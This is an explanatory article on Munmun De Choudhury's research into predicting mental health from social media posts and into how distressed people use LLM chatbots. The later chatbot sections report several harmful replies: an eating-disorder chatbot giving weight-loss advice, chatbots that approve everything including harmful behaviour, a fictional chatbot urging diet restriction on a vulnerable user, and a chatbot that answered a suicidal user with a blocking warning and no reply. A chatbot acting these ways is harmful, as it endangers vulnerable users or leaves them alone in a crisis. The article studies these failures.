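# Munmun De Choudhury on chatbots, mental health and the wellbeing of users

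## Estimating mental health from social media posts

Munmun De Choudhury is a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) who studies how people's mental health shows in what they write online, and how online systems affect it. She became known for her work on social media. In the early 2010s, she and her co-authors showed that a computer could detect signs of depression in ordinary tweets. Much of her recent work concerns large language model (LLM) chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate replies using a model trained on very large amounts of text. Her views on chatbots carry weight because people in distress now tell them things they used to post on forums, and she has spent more than a decade studying how much a machine can infer from such text and how often it is wrong about a person. The World Health Organization has sought her advice on loneliness, and she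 sits on OpenAI's council on wellbeing.

De Choudhury grew up in Tripura, in northeast India, and finished a PhD in computer science at Arizona State University in 2011. She did postdoctoral work at Microsoft Research in Redmond, joined Georgia Tech in 2014 and became a full professor there in August 2025. SIGCHI, the main professional society for human-computer interaction, gave her its Societal Impact Award in 2023 and inducted her into its academy a year later. Georgia Tech credits her with pioneering the computational use of social media data for mental health, but her students and co-authors have done much of the field's work since. Stevie Chancellor reviewed the field's methods and ethics, and Koustuv Saha applied its causal techniques to psychiatric drugs. Sindhu Ernala found that models trained on stand-ins for a diagnosis did poorly on real patients. Sachin Pendse has written on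 consent, and Mohit Chandra has tested chatbots on questions about psychiatric medication.

Most of the early studies use a classifier, a statistical model that sorts cases into groups, such as likely depressed or not, based on measured features. To train one, researchers need a label for every case, which is the answer the classifier should reproduce, such as a questionnaire score or a clinician's diagnosis. De Choudhury began more modestly in 2012, working with Scott Counts and Michael Gamon at Microsoft to catalogue the moods people express on Twitter and sort them by how pleasant and how intense they were.

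### Predicting depression from tweets

Doctors have no reliable laboratory test for most mental illnesses, so they rely on what patients and relatives recall, usually from the previous weeks or months. Tweets are dated and people write them during the day, so a year of someone's tweets might contain signs of an illness from before anyone noticed it. In *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013) looked for such signs.

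The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where workers do small tasks for money, and paid each of them 90 cents to fill in questionnaires. The main one was the CES-D, a 20-item screening test that asks how often in the past week a person had symptoms such as loneliness or crying spells, and gives a score from 0 to 60. They included a second depression test as a check, because someone clicking at random would be unlikely to get similar results on both. Of the 1,583 people who finished, 637 agreed to share their Twitter accounts. The researchers discarded careless answers, then kept 476 people who reported a diagnosis of depression that had begun within roughly the past year.

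The team labelled people by their CES-D scores. A score of 16 is a common cut-off, but it includes many people who are not depressed, so the team chose 22. That put 171 people in the depressed group and 305 in the other. However, according to the researchers' description of the selection, all 476 had reported a recent diagnosis, so the 305 "non-depressed" users appear to be people who had few symptoms in the week of the survey, rather than people who had never been ill.

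For the depressed group the team collected every tweet from the year before the reported onset, and for the others every tweet from the year before the survey, about 2.2 million in all. From these they computed 43 measures per person per day:

- activity, such as the number of posts, the share of replies, and an "insomnia index" comparing posts between 9 pm and 6 am with posts in the daytime;
- the circle of people with whom the user exchanged replies, including its size and how tightly it was knit;
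- emotion and style, which software scored from word lists, down to the use of articles and pronouns;
- the vocabulary of depression, which the team mined from 900,000 questions and answers on Yahoo! Answers, and the names of antidepressants.

They reduced each year-long series to its average, variance, irregularity and "momentum" (whether a given day was above or below the days before it). Adding age, gender, education and income brought the total to 188 numbers per person.

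The depressed users posted 38% less than the others, used first-person pronouns 68% more and third-person pronouns 71% less, and were most active late in the evening. To turn these differences into predictions, De Choudhury and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which treats each person as a point in space and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups. With 188 numbers per person and only 476 people, a model can easily memorise its training cases, so the team combined overlapping features and tested the model by cross-validation. They trained it on nine tenths of the people, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone.

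The best version had a precision of 0.742, meaning 74% of the people it flagged belonged to the depressed group. Its recall was 0.629, so it identified 63% of that group. The headline accuracy was about 70%, or 72% averaged over both groups. This is a modest gain over the 64% that a program would have scored on the same people by labelling everybody "not depressed". A version using only writing style reached 68%, while one using only age, gender, education and income reached 51%, below the 64% baseline.

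### What 70% means outside the sample

In the study, more than a third of the people were depressed. In the general population far fewer are, and this changes what a flag is worth. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy people whom the classifier flags) and *p* the share of people who are depressed, then

share of flags that are right = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The 2013 paper doesn't report the false-alarm rate *f*, but it can be estimated from other figures. Catching 63% of the 171 people with depression makes 108 correct flags. If those are 74% of all flags, about 38 of the 305 people without depression were wrongly flagged, a false-alarm rate of 12%. But that rate implies an overall accuracy of 79%, well above the reported figure. If the researchers computed precision as if the two groups were the same size, the rate would be 22%, which fits the reported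 accuracy better. Both rates are worth trying in the calculation.

We can estimate *p* from surveys that De Choudhury and colleagues cite, in which 3–5% of men and 8–10% of women in North America have a major depressive episode in a given year. The midpoint of these figures is 6.5%.

| | The study's 476 users | 10,000 people, 12% false alarms | 10,000 people, 22% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 171 | 650 | 650 |
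| Depressed and flagged | 108 | 409 | 409 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 37 | 1,147 | 2,045 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 26% | 74% | 83% |

So between three in four and five in six of the people flagged would not be depressed, and the classifier would still miss 241 people who were. The classifier has the same error rates in the left and right columns, but it wrongly flags more people in the right-hand columns because many more of them are healthy. If anything, the calculation understates the errors, since the error rates were measured on paid survey-takers with public accounts and may well be higher among everybody else.

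How much these errors matter depends on what happens after a user is flagged. The researchers imagined private software that would warn users of a rising risk and point them to sources of help. Many false alarms may be tolerable for that purpose, but not if an employer or insurer could see them. Errors about individuals also do less damage when the aim is to estimate a rate for a whole city or country, provided the errors are stable enough to correct for. De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013) estimated depression at the population level in *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, which won a Test of Time award in 2022.

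### From depression to suicidal ideation

Twitter users often write where friends and colleagues can see them. Reddit, a site made up of topic forums, lets people post under a pseudonym and abandon it afterwards. In their 2014 paper *Mental Health Discourse on reddit*, De Choudhury and De studied about 27,000 users of the site's mental health forums and found that only about 4.5% posted from such throwaway accounts. These users wrote with less inhibition, and their posts received 27% more emotional support in replies.

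This candour let researchers use Reddit to study suicidal ideation, which means thinking about or planning suicide. Most people with a mental illness never experience it, and research on those who do has tended to begin after an attempt, when hindsight can distort people's accounts. In *Discovering Shifts to Suicidal Ideation from Mental Health Content in Social Media*, De Choudhury, Kiciman and colleagues (2016) instead took people who had posted on 14 mental health subreddits between February and August 2014 and checked who started a thread on r/SuicideWatch, a support forum for people contemplating suicide, in the next three months. They found 440 such users and compared them with 440 drawn at random from the 28,831 who never posted there in either period.

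The label in this study therefore records whether someone posted on a particular forum. A clinical psychologist and two of the forum's moderators confirmed that its posts express suicidal thoughts. But someone who had such thoughts and didn't share them, or switched to a throwaway account to share them, would be labeled as not having them.

Users who later moved to r/SuicideWatch had written posts about twice as long as other users' posts, had used "I" far more and "we" and "you" less, and had received shorter replies. A classifier that combined all the measures with the words in the posts was 80% accurate on 176 users the researchers had set aside for testing. It correctly identified 68 of the 88 who moved to r/SuicideWatch and wrongly flagged 15 of the 88 who did not.

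The researchers created the even split themselves, however. On the actual forums, about 65 users stayed for every one who moved. If the classifier were run on all of them with the same error rates, it would flag 340 people correctly and about 4,900 wrongly. De Choudhury and colleagues rightly warned against using their markers as a blanket filter. But they also suggested giving moderators a "risk list" of users predicted to become suicidal. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with these numbers, because the list would have about fourteen wrong names for each right one.

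### Matching, and the comments that went with lower risk

Predicting an outcome does not explain what caused it. Someone who writes "no friends" may later turn to r/SuicideWatch because of loneliness, or because of a depression that also shows in everything else they write. A randomized experiment would settle this, but nobody can randomly assign people to be lonely. The usual substitute is propensity score matching, which compares people who did and did not experience something but were about equally likely to experience it.

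The 2016 study estimated how using a particular word affected a user's likelihood of later posting on r/SuicideWatch. For "depression", for example, the researchers first trained a model to estimate, from everything a user had written before, how likely that user was to write the word. This estimate is called the propensity score. They sorted users by score into ten strata, so that people within a stratum had similar histories although only some had used the word. Within each stratum, they compared the share of people who later posted on r/SuicideWatch between those who had used the word and those who hadn't. They dropped strata with too few people in either group and averaged the remaining differences to get the estimated effect. They repeated this process for each of 11,278 words and two-word phrases.

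The effect was 30% for "depression" and 51% for "no friends", while "counseling" was associated with a drop of at least half. The sample was built so that half its users had moved to r/SuicideWatch, so these figures do not apply to Reddit as a whole. Results for single words are also somewhat suspect, because a search through eleven thousand terms will produce flukes. "Shirt" scored as high as "no friends", and the largest drop was for "captain", which eleven people had used. The better evidence is that many of the high-scoring terms fell into groups that clinicians would recognise, including hopelessness, anxiety and loneliness.

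In *The Language of Social Support in Social Media*, De Choudhury and Kıcıman (2017) then used the method to study whether the comments people receive make a difference. They kept the same 880 users, but the treatment was now a word in a comment that the user had received. They also added a check that few studies of this type include, in which two raters, one of them a mental health professional, read pairs of posts from people who were comparable according to the method. The pairs mostly looked alike in the higher strata but often differed in the lowest three, where one pair matched a person who had not showered for a week with someone discussing the sound of a headset microphone. The researchers discarded those three strata and recalculated the effects.

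Next they sampled 200 comments containing the words with the strongest effects and sorted them by type of support. Among comments with words associated with lower risk, 31% gave esteem support (expressing confidence in the person) and 23% gave network support (telling the person that they belong to a group of people who have been through the same thing). Among comments with words associated with higher risk, 40% simply acknowledged the person's feelings, 23% gave information or advice, and only 5% gave network support.

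The study cannot establish whether "you can do it" protects people or "I understand you are depressed" harms them, because matching balances only what the researchers measured, here the words in earlier posts and comments. It does not account for a user's psychiatric history or what happened to them that morning, and commenters respond to hints of such things that a word count misses. "Am sorry", "medication" and "suicide" were among the words in comments associated with higher risk. People write those words to someone who already seems to be in a bad way, so the comments may reflect existing risk rather than cause it. The outcome measure is also ambiguous, since a commenter who persuades a suicidal person to ask for help on r/SuicideWatch has probably done some good, but the analysis would count it as harm.

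The protective findings are also statistically weaker. A z-score measures how far a result lies from what chance would produce, and researchers usually look for a score above 2 or below -2. The twenty words listed as raising risk all score about 4 or 5. Of the twenty listed as lowering it, only "gently" and "sure of" meet that threshold. De Choudhury and Kıcıman acknowledge that unobserved differences rule out strong causal claims. The study is best read as a source of hypotheses about support, and the one about esteem and belonging is plausible enough to test in a trial.

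### Later applications and newer methods

Researchers soon applied the same methods to other problems. In *A Social Media Study on the Effects of Psychiatric Medication Use*, Saha, Sugar and colleagues (2019) matched 23,191 Twitter users who reported taking antidepressants with similar people among 283,374 who did not. They linked SSRIs, the most widely prescribed family, with worsening symptoms and the older tricyclics with improvement, but warned readers not to use these results to choose or compare drugs. In the same year, Chancellor, De Choudhury and colleagues searched Reddit for the unapproved remedies, such as the plant kratom, that people try when they want to stop taking opioids.

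During the COVID-19 pandemic, Saha, De Choudhury and others found more expressions of anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts in American tweets from the spring of 2020 than in tweets from a year earlier. A team including De Choudhury and Srijan Kumar, a colleague at Georgia Tech, also found that anxiety rose more among people who shared false claims about the virus than among similar users who did not.

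The accuracy figures from 2013 and 2016 are out of date. Those classifiers relied heavily on word counts, whereas newer ones use neural language models that process whole passages, and they draw on evidence beyond the user's own posts. *Beyond text*, a recent study of suicide risk on Reddit, adds a map of who interacts with whom, because text alone can miss people who never state their distress outright. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) follows users over time and includes the conversation around them. Both try to detect suicidal thoughts that people don't disclose. A 2023 meta-analysis by Hallford and colleagues estimated that only 46.3% of people with suicidal thoughts disclose them.

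These methods can find people whom a search for explicit statements misses. But because the events they predict are rare, most of their flags can still be wrong. On the forums in the 2016 study, a classifier with the same recall would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 17% to about 1.2% for half of its flags to be correct.

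## Checking the estimates against patients, and the effects of using them

The error rates above depend on the labels being right. If a label records a forum post or a tweet rather than a diagnosis, a classifier can reproduce it well and still be poor at recognising illness. By the late 2010s much of the field relied on proxy labels, which replace a diagnosis with something like a public post in which someone says they have the condition. Researchers like these labels because they can collect hundreds without meeting a patient. De Choudhury and several co-authors tested how well proxy labels work on real patients.

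### Proxy labels in the clinic

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, compared three proxy labels for schizophrenia, all taken from Twitter:

- following the account of a schizophrenia support organisation (861 users);
- tweeting about one's own diagnosis (412 users);
- tweeting about one's own diagnosis, where psychiatrists had also read the surrounding posts and thought the claim genuine (153 of 635 users).

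The team trained one classifier on each group, using random Twitter users with similar levels of activity for comparison. For a fourth, it used Facebook or Twitter archives shared by 88 patients with schizophrenia and 55 healthy volunteers, all of whom clinicians had examined in person. The team kept 20 of these patients and 9 of the volunteers out of the training and tested all four classifiers on them.

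| Label used in training | Accuracy on its own kind of data | Accuracy on the 29 people | Patients found, of 20 | Healthy people wrongly flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 89% | 21% | 2 | 5 |
| Reports a diagnosis | 72% | 48% | 12 | 7 |
| Reports a diagnosis, psychiatrists agree | 80% | 55% | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 72% | 76% | 14 | 1 |

All three proxy classifiers scored below the 69% that a program would have scored by calling all 29 people patients. The classifier that performed best on its own data did worst on these people. Given one patient and one healthy person, it rated the healthy person as more likely to be ill about four times out of five.

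People who follow a schizophrenia charity include carers, clinicians and campaigners, and they tweet about stigma, care and mental health. The researchers had removed anyone who mentioned schizophrenia from the comparison group, so the two groups were easy to tell apart. But the classifier had learned to spot people who talk about mental health, and most of the patients didn't. It flagged one healthy volunteer because of casual remarks about things being bad for their "mental health". Another of the proxy classifiers missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies. Cross-validation can't catch this kind of mistake, because the test cases are labelled in the same faulty way as the training cases.

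However, the test included only 29 people, which is very few. The two classifiers based on self-reported diagnoses differ by two people, and so do the patient-trained classifier and the blanket guess. The results are also confounded by a change of site, because the proxy classifiers learned from tweets, while 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues checked whether language on the two sites was similar and got scores of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers, where 1 is identical. But on a similar measure, the charity followers' tweets scored 0.907 against the patients' posts, which the researchers counted as the poorest match of the three. So 0.84 isn't very reassuring, and some of the drop in performance probably comes from changing sites. A clinic would face the same problem, since its patients use whichever site they like.

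The result also bears on De Choudhury's own 2016 study of suicidal ideation, which used posting on r/SuicideWatch, a form of affiliation, as its label. The practice has continued despite the criticism, and *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) still had to warn researchers against inferring a diagnosis from forum membership or a self-declaration.

### The review of 75 papers

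In *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020) reviewed 75 papers published between 2013 and 2018 to see how common such problems were beyond the schizophrenia study. Nearly half studied depression, 30 used Twitter and 54 used English-language data.

Their main complaint is that researchers seldom established what they were measuring. Twenty-five papers labelled people by the communities they joined or the accounts they followed, and 17 by what they disclosed about themselves. Only one used diagnostic codes from medical records. Thirty-three accepted their first set of labels without checking them. The studies of anxiety never defined it, though the word can mean a group of disorders, a symptom of something else or a passing feeling.

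The comparison groups had the same weakness. In 22 papers, researchers counted people as healthy because they had not mentioned being ill. Many ill people never mention it, so some must have ended up in the healthy group, and a classifier trained on that group would learn to treat their way of writing as normal.

Chancellor and De Choudhury also checked the 75 papers for five facts needed to repeat a study: the number of cases, the number of features, the algorithm, the validation method and the performance. Only 32 papers gave all five, and the number of features was missing most often. Few papers reported sensitivity or specificity, which readers can use to work out the rate of false alarms.

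The review recommends that future authors explain how they checked the labels in both groups, where the data came from, what they did about bias, and how they selected features and tuned the algorithm, and that they analyze the errors. These requests are sensible, but they omit two things a clinician would want even more: a test on people recruited in a different way, and an estimate of how many flags would be wrong at the rate of illness in the population where the tool will be used.

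### Working with patients who agree to take part

Michael Birnbaum, a psychiatrist then at Zucker Hillside Hospital in New York, has been De Choudhury's main clinical partner in this work. In 2017 they and their colleagues had clinicians judge whether strangers' tweets about having schizophrenia were genuine. This removed jokes and noise, but the clinicians knew nothing about the people beyond their tweets. The team then recruited patients aged 15 to 35 from psychiatric departments, confirmed each diagnosis with a structured interview, and asked participants to download and share their own archives.

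When patients consent to share their hospital records, researchers can also compare each person with their own past instead of with strangers. Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2019) did this in *Detecting Relapse in Youth with Psychotic Disorders*, using 52,815 Facebook posts from 51 young people with recent-onset psychosis. In the month before a relapse put them in hospital, participants used more words about anger and death and fewer about work and friends than in healthier periods. The classifier's specificity was 0.71, so it wrongly flagged roughly three in ten of the healthier periods, which is too many for a tool that would alert a doctor each time.

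De Choudhury is now trying a similar approach with teenagers. She and John Constantino, who heads behavioral and mental health at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, are developing a tool that would monitor a teenager's social media and send alerts when their mental health seems to be getting worse. According to Georgia CEO's *Children's and GT Test Teen Mental Health Social Media Tool* (2026), the study will enrol 200 people aged 13 to 17 who have been to an emergency department with severe mental health problems and now receive outpatient care. They will donate past social media data, which the researchers will compare with the dates of their emergency visits to see whether the model could have predicted those visits. WSB Radio reported that the team was recruiting and the tool was still in development.

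Live monitoring would come only after that, with three levels of alert. The mildest is a message to the teenager, suggesting a pause or a different way of looking at what they have seen. The second goes to the parents. The two public accounts of the third level differ on when it applies. Georgia CEO describes it as a call to 911 when the tool identifies an imminent risk. In Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI-driven social media monitoring tool aims to identify teen mental health decline* (2026), Constantino gives stricter conditions, requiring that the teenager has communicated an overt risk of harm and that the parents are out of reach or unable to respond.

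The higher bar is better because false alarms add up under continuous monitoring. Suppose the tool assessed each of the 200 teenagers once a day and was wrong on 1% of ordinary days. It would send two false alerts a day across the group, or between three and four per teenager per year. That is bearable if the alert is a private message, but a mistaken emergency call can bring police to the door, and a teenager who has been through that once may well uninstall the tool.

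The design avoids the worst faults of the earlier studies, since it takes outcomes from hospital records and all participants have opted in. But all of them have already had a crisis, so the error rates will not apply to ordinary teenagers, though Constantino hopes for a safeguard relevant to every young smartphone user. De Choudhury told Contemporary Pediatrics that wider use would need careful validation first. The funding comes from the Pediatric Technology Center, a joint venture of the hospital and Georgia Tech, whose co-director, Emelianov (2024), announced Constantino and De Choudhury as co-leads of one of the center's research areas. An independent evaluation would therefore be worth having before any hospital adopts the tool.

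### How people respond to being watched

A classifier may also change the behaviour it measures. The best evidence for this in De Choudhury's work comes from a study of moderation. Pro-eating disorder communities present disordered eating as a way of life rather than an illness. Instagram tried to suppress them by blocking searches for some of their hashtags and attaching warnings to others. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see what effect this had.

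Users respelled the tags, turning "thighgap" into "thyghgapp", and the spellings grew more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the communities that used the altered tags. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) adds that posts under these tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the larger community. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues followed up with a study of more than two million posts, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), and found that newcomers were driving the change. This suggests that the odd spellings had become a sign of membership as well as a way round the filter. Altered tags later kept such content circulating on TikTok too, according to *Visions of recovery*.

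The study can't establish the claim in the full headline of Georgia Tech's article that banning words "makes it worse". The people who invent new spellings are probably the most committed members, so their posts might have been more extreme under any policy. The researchers also had no way to count the people who searched for a blocked tag, found nothing and gave up. They did show that blocking failed to remove the community. Chancellor proposed leaving the terms searchable, with links to help on the results page and recovery-related terms among the suggestions.

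This is more worrying for prediction, because a classifier trained on what people write when they think nobody is assessing them may stop working once they know they are being assessed. People with the most to hide have the strongest reason to change how they write.

Employees have a further reason to be wary, because the person reading the result may control their pay. In *Algorithmic Power or Punishment*, Das Swain, Gao and colleagues (2023) asked information workers about "passive sensing", in which devices collect data in the background and software infers how well someone is performing or feeling. Georgia Tech's *Examining the Boundaries of Using AI 'Sensing' to Understand Office Workers' Performance* summarises the answers. Workers often accepted monitoring of work activity on work devices, but found work apps on their own devices harder to accept. Some saw no reason for a machine to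 sense things they wouldn't tell a supervisor, while others wanted sleep and commuting data included so they could learn from it.

Participants agreed much more on who should see an inference first. They wanted to see it themselves, with time to change something or supply missing context, such as paternity leave. They thought it should go to anyone else only later, if at all. The mildest alert in the Atlanta trial follows this order, but the two stronger ones don't.

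### Whether early help can justify inference without consent

Most studies in this field used people's public posts without asking their permission, and ethics committees often treat public data as outside the rules on human subjects. *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States from Social Media* (Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) discusses this gap in oversight first. It also covers doubts about validity and the consequences for everyone affected by a prediction, including the risk of misuse. These problems compound one another because a committee that never reviews a study will not check whether its labels are sound, and people who are wrongly labelled may never find out.

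In *Who Is the "Human" in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury (2019) analysed 55 papers on predicting mental health from social media. The same individual could appear as a patient in need of help, a social media user or a row of data. They argue that this way of writing can dehumanise the people the research is meant to benefit. A paper may open with the suffering of people with depression and then treat them only as cases to sort, without asking whether any of them would want the result.

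*Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data*, by Pendse, Stapleton and colleagues (2024), again including De Choudhury, proposes that mental health services build in affirmative consent as a remedy. People would actively choose how a service collects, shares and profits from their data, and agreeing to a site's terms of use would not count as consent.

There is a serious case for making these predictions without consent. People who hide suicidal thoughts are the least likely to sign a consent form, and a missed warning can't be undone. Doctors already break confidentiality when a life is in immediate danger. The predictions are also getting better. *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, describes language models that used teenagers' smartphone data to predict depressed moods within days. If a platform could do that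 for millions of people, some might die while it waited for each of them to opt in.

But this argument holds only if most flags are right and the response helps, and the evidence for both is weak. On the forums in the 2016 study, about fourteen flags in fifteen would have been wrong. None of the studies described so far measured whether people did better because a classifier had flagged them. The comparison with doctors is also weak, because a doctor usually acts on what a patient has said or done in front of them, while these systems guess what someone hasn't said.

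Skipping consent also makes the predictions worse. Without it, researchers usually have to use proxy labels, and Ernala and colleagues found that predictions based on those labels failed on real patients. So privacy and accuracy mostly don't conflict when someone is building a classifier, but they do when a platform decides whom to monitor. In that situation, the case for acting without permission is strongest when a person has openly said they are about to hurt themselves, because no inference is needed. The objection to skipping consent is weaker for estimates of a whole city's mental health, since nobody acts on any one person's result.

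Consent has limits. A 14-year-old whose parents and psychiatrist all favour monitoring may find it hard to refuse, and in the Atlanta trial Constantino recruits from the service he runs. According to Georgia CEO, the signals De Choudhury's lab has used also include the support or negative feedback a user receives, and the people who wrote those comments have not opted in.

Convincing evidence for inference without consent would have to show that alerts prevent more self-harm than false alarms and concealment cause. The Atlanta trial can supply only part of that evidence, because everyone in it will have agreed to the tool. Even if the tool works well, the results will be weak evidence about teenagers who would have refused it.

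## How people in distress use chatbots, and the harms they report

An LLM chatbot replies to its user, whereas the systems described so far analyse what people write to one another. It can therefore help or harm someone directly, often without a doctor, relative or moderator knowing about the conversation. A year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, De Choudhury, Pendse and Kumar (2023), in *Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health*, considered what this could mean for care. By then, some Reddit users were crediting ChatGPT with saving their lives, and the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States had shut down its support chatbot for giving users advice on dieting and weight loss. The supplier had added generative AI to the chatbot without the association's staff knowing.

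The article takes four possible uses from an essay by the psychiatrist Tom Insel and describes the potential benefits and risks of each.

| Use | Possible benefits | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy by chatbot | Help at any hour and with less stigma, in a country where over half of counties have no psychiatrist | No real relationship; missed signs of distress |
| Crisis lines | Matching callers with suitable volunteers and suggesting what the volunteers might say | Ignorance of the caller's circumstances; training on private conversations without consent |
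| Advice to clinicians | Quick access to research, side effects and patient records | Wrong or untested treatments; unclear liability |
| Remote care | Less paperwork; practice cases for trainee counsellors | Leaks of private data; bias; a colder service |

De Choudhury and colleagues mainly recommend a "safety-first" approach, in which LLMs assist professionals, who remain responsible for the final decisions, and do not work as therapists on their own. This can work in a hospital or on a crisis line, where a professional is already present, but it does little for someone who opens ChatGPT at night because they can't get an appointment.

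That kind of use has become common, as the article predicted. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a ranking that put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI in 2025. The article's warning that LLMs would serve people outside the English-speaking majority less well has also proved correct. De Choudhury and her co-authors were less accurate about relationships. They thought that chatbots would struggle to form a bond with users, because chatbots have no feelings of their own and can't read a face or a pause. But some users formed a bond easily, and its strength caused the problems.

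### What 21 users did with their chatbots

Most of these users rely on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are not designed or approved as mental health treatments. For *The Typing Cure* (2024), Song, Pendse and colleagues, including De Choudhury and Kumar, interviewed 21 people who had used LLM chatbots for support.

The team recruited people through personal referrals and advertisements on social media, Reddit forums about chatbots, and support forums, including one for survivors of car accidents. The researchers used a screening questionnaire to choose participants who differed in nationality, gender and experience of care. The participants were aged 21 to 62 and came from every inhabited continent. The researchers spoke to each for about an hour by video.

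None of the 21 participants first used a chatbot for their mental health. Suraj and Mina (all names are pseudonyms) had wanted help with programming. Andre tried ChatGPT when he was depressed, his psychologist was unavailable and he felt the subject was too much to put on a friend. João had stopped confiding in therapists after one passed on his secrets. Riley used ChatGPT to discuss erectile dysfunction, which he was uncomfortable raising with another person. De Choudhury had also seen people write more openly on Reddit when they used throwaway accounts.

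Participants used chatbots to fill whatever role was missing, such as diary, wellness coach or partner for rehearsing difficult conversations. Nour gave her chatbot the family history she had learned therapists expect. Farah described her ex-boyfriend's behaviour to ChatGPT to work out his diagnosis, which no therapist would offer for someone they had never met. Most people kept their other sources of help. After her second car accident, Taylor phoned friends, posted on Reddit, emailed her therapist and talked to Replika, a companion chatbot.

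Some of the harm came from changes or limits the companies had imposed. Qiao, who has a history of childhood trauma, treated her chatbot as a lover and felt afraid when an update made it less willing to play that part. When Dayo wrote about suicide, she got a red warning and no reply, even after refreshing the page, and felt alone. The company presumably added the warning to prevent dangerous advice.

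### Therapeutic alignment

Song and her co-authors use "therapeutic alignment" to mean designing an AI system to follow the values that make human support healing. They take these values from psychotherapy research, which suggests that very different schools of therapy work about equally well because they share certain elements. These include mutual trust, acceptance without judgement, an agreed explanation of the distress, and actions that improve the person's daily life.

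Ashwini, a 21-year-old in the United States with ADHD and autism, was overwhelmed by work and needed rest, but ChatGPT kept suggesting ways to be more productive. She said her friends would have known that she had to stop. The tips might have been good answers to a question about finishing a project, but they were misaligned as support because they pushed her towards more of the work that was exhausting her.

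Yet Ashwini also called ChatGPT "excellent" for the task paralysis, or trouble getting started, that comes with her ADHD. Similar advice can therefore help or harm her depending on the day, and the chatbot can judge her state only from what she types. Song and colleagues conclude that the user and the chatbot produce alignment together. That describes the interviews well, but it makes alignment hard to use as a standard, since a developer could blame a bad outcome on how the person used the product.

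The values can also conflict. Participants valued acceptance without judgement, but some worried that a chatbot that always approves would also endorse harmful behaviour. The paper lists the values without ranking them, so it gives designers little help in deciding when a chatbot should stop agreeing with a user, as a good therapist would.

### Advice from another culture

ChatGPT told Umar, who lives in Nigeria, to see a therapist. He explained that there are hardly any where he lives and that people there would first suggest prayer. Aditi, in India, got advice about her family that assumed Western family relationships. Jiho, in South Korea, said that using ChatGPT was "like chatting with a person in California". Though fluent in Korean, he wrote to it in English because it handled Korean honorifics badly. This fits tests cited by De Choudhury and colleagues, in which LLMs gave poorer answers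 to health questions in other languages than in English.

Pendse, De Choudhury, Kumar and others had already written about such mismatches in *From Treatment to Healing* (2022), which proposes a "decolonial" approach to digital mental health. Colonial rule spread the categories and treatments of Western psychiatry to much of the world. In a decolonial approach, these are no longer the standard for everyone. The approach starts from how a person and their community understand the distress, and it involves questioning who gets to decide what counts as illness or recovery. Firuza, one of the chatbot users, had handled this in her own way before she tried a chatbot, by seeing two psychologists, one who understood how people in her home country think about distress and another who knew the country she had moved to.

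The idea would change both what chatbots recommend and how researchers judge them. Song and her co-authors suggest asking whether users feel better by their own definition of healing, instead of relying only on diagnostic categories. They also propose smaller models tuned to particular cultures and needs, which users could choose among.

Fitting in with local custom doesn't help everyone. Mina, who is bisexual and lives in South Korea, found ChatGPT more accepting than her parents, which she attributed to its American background. A model tuned to majority opinion around her might have repeated the attitudes she was trying to get away from. A chatbot that respects custom must also offer a suicidal person more than prayer. The interviews included only one or two people from most countries, so they are evidence that such clashes happen, but not of what Nigerians or Koreans in general would want.

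### From a chatbot's reply to a psychological harm

Harms came up in the interviews, but *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) set out to catalogue them. The team, which included De Choudhury and several Microsoft researchers, surveyed people with lived experience of a mental health condition or of seeking care for one. Between July and September 2024, 283 people described occasions when a chatbot had affected them badly. The researchers analysed 290 accounts, 70% of them about ChatGPT. In about half, the person said the effect had interfered with daily activities. The effects most often lasted a few days or a few weeks, though 11 people reported more than a year.

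The team used these accounts to list 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological harms and 15 kinds of context, such as a person's medical history or their reason for using the chatbot. Seven representatives of mental health communities then reviewed the list over three one-hour workshops, picked the risks they considered most pressing and suggested remedies.

Chandra and his co-authors separate the lists to trace a chain from what the chatbot does, through the user's circumstances, to the harm. They illustrate it with fictional characters assembled from survey answers. One of them, Leah, asks a chatbot late at night how to feel less stressed and take back control of her life.

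1. *Behaviour.* The chatbot suggests restricting her diet "to regain discipline", or hours of intense exercise. The researchers class this as a harmful suggestion.
2. *Context.* Leah has struggled for months with stress and her body image. She is exhausted, anxious and alone, and she has been fighting exactly these habits.
3. *Harm.* The reply strengthens her worst thoughts about herself and nudges her back towards behaviour that could damage her health. The researchers class this as physiological harm.

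Someone without that history might ignore the reply. A reviewer who saw only the chatbot's message would probably find it poor advice, but couldn't know how dangerous it was for Leah. The chain is useful in practice because it shows what that reviewer would miss. This is a reason to test chatbots with information about the user as well as a question.

The paper pairs Leah with John, who has ADHD and wants to calm down after an argument with his sister. His chatbot advises him to express his anger more directly. He dismisses the advice, and the only effect is that he trusts the chatbot less. Chandra and colleagues present the two stories as one behaviour with different effects in different contexts. But the advice also differs, and telling someone to eat less is arguably worse than telling them to show their anger. The stories are therefore useful for thinking about design, but they can't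 isolate the effect of context.

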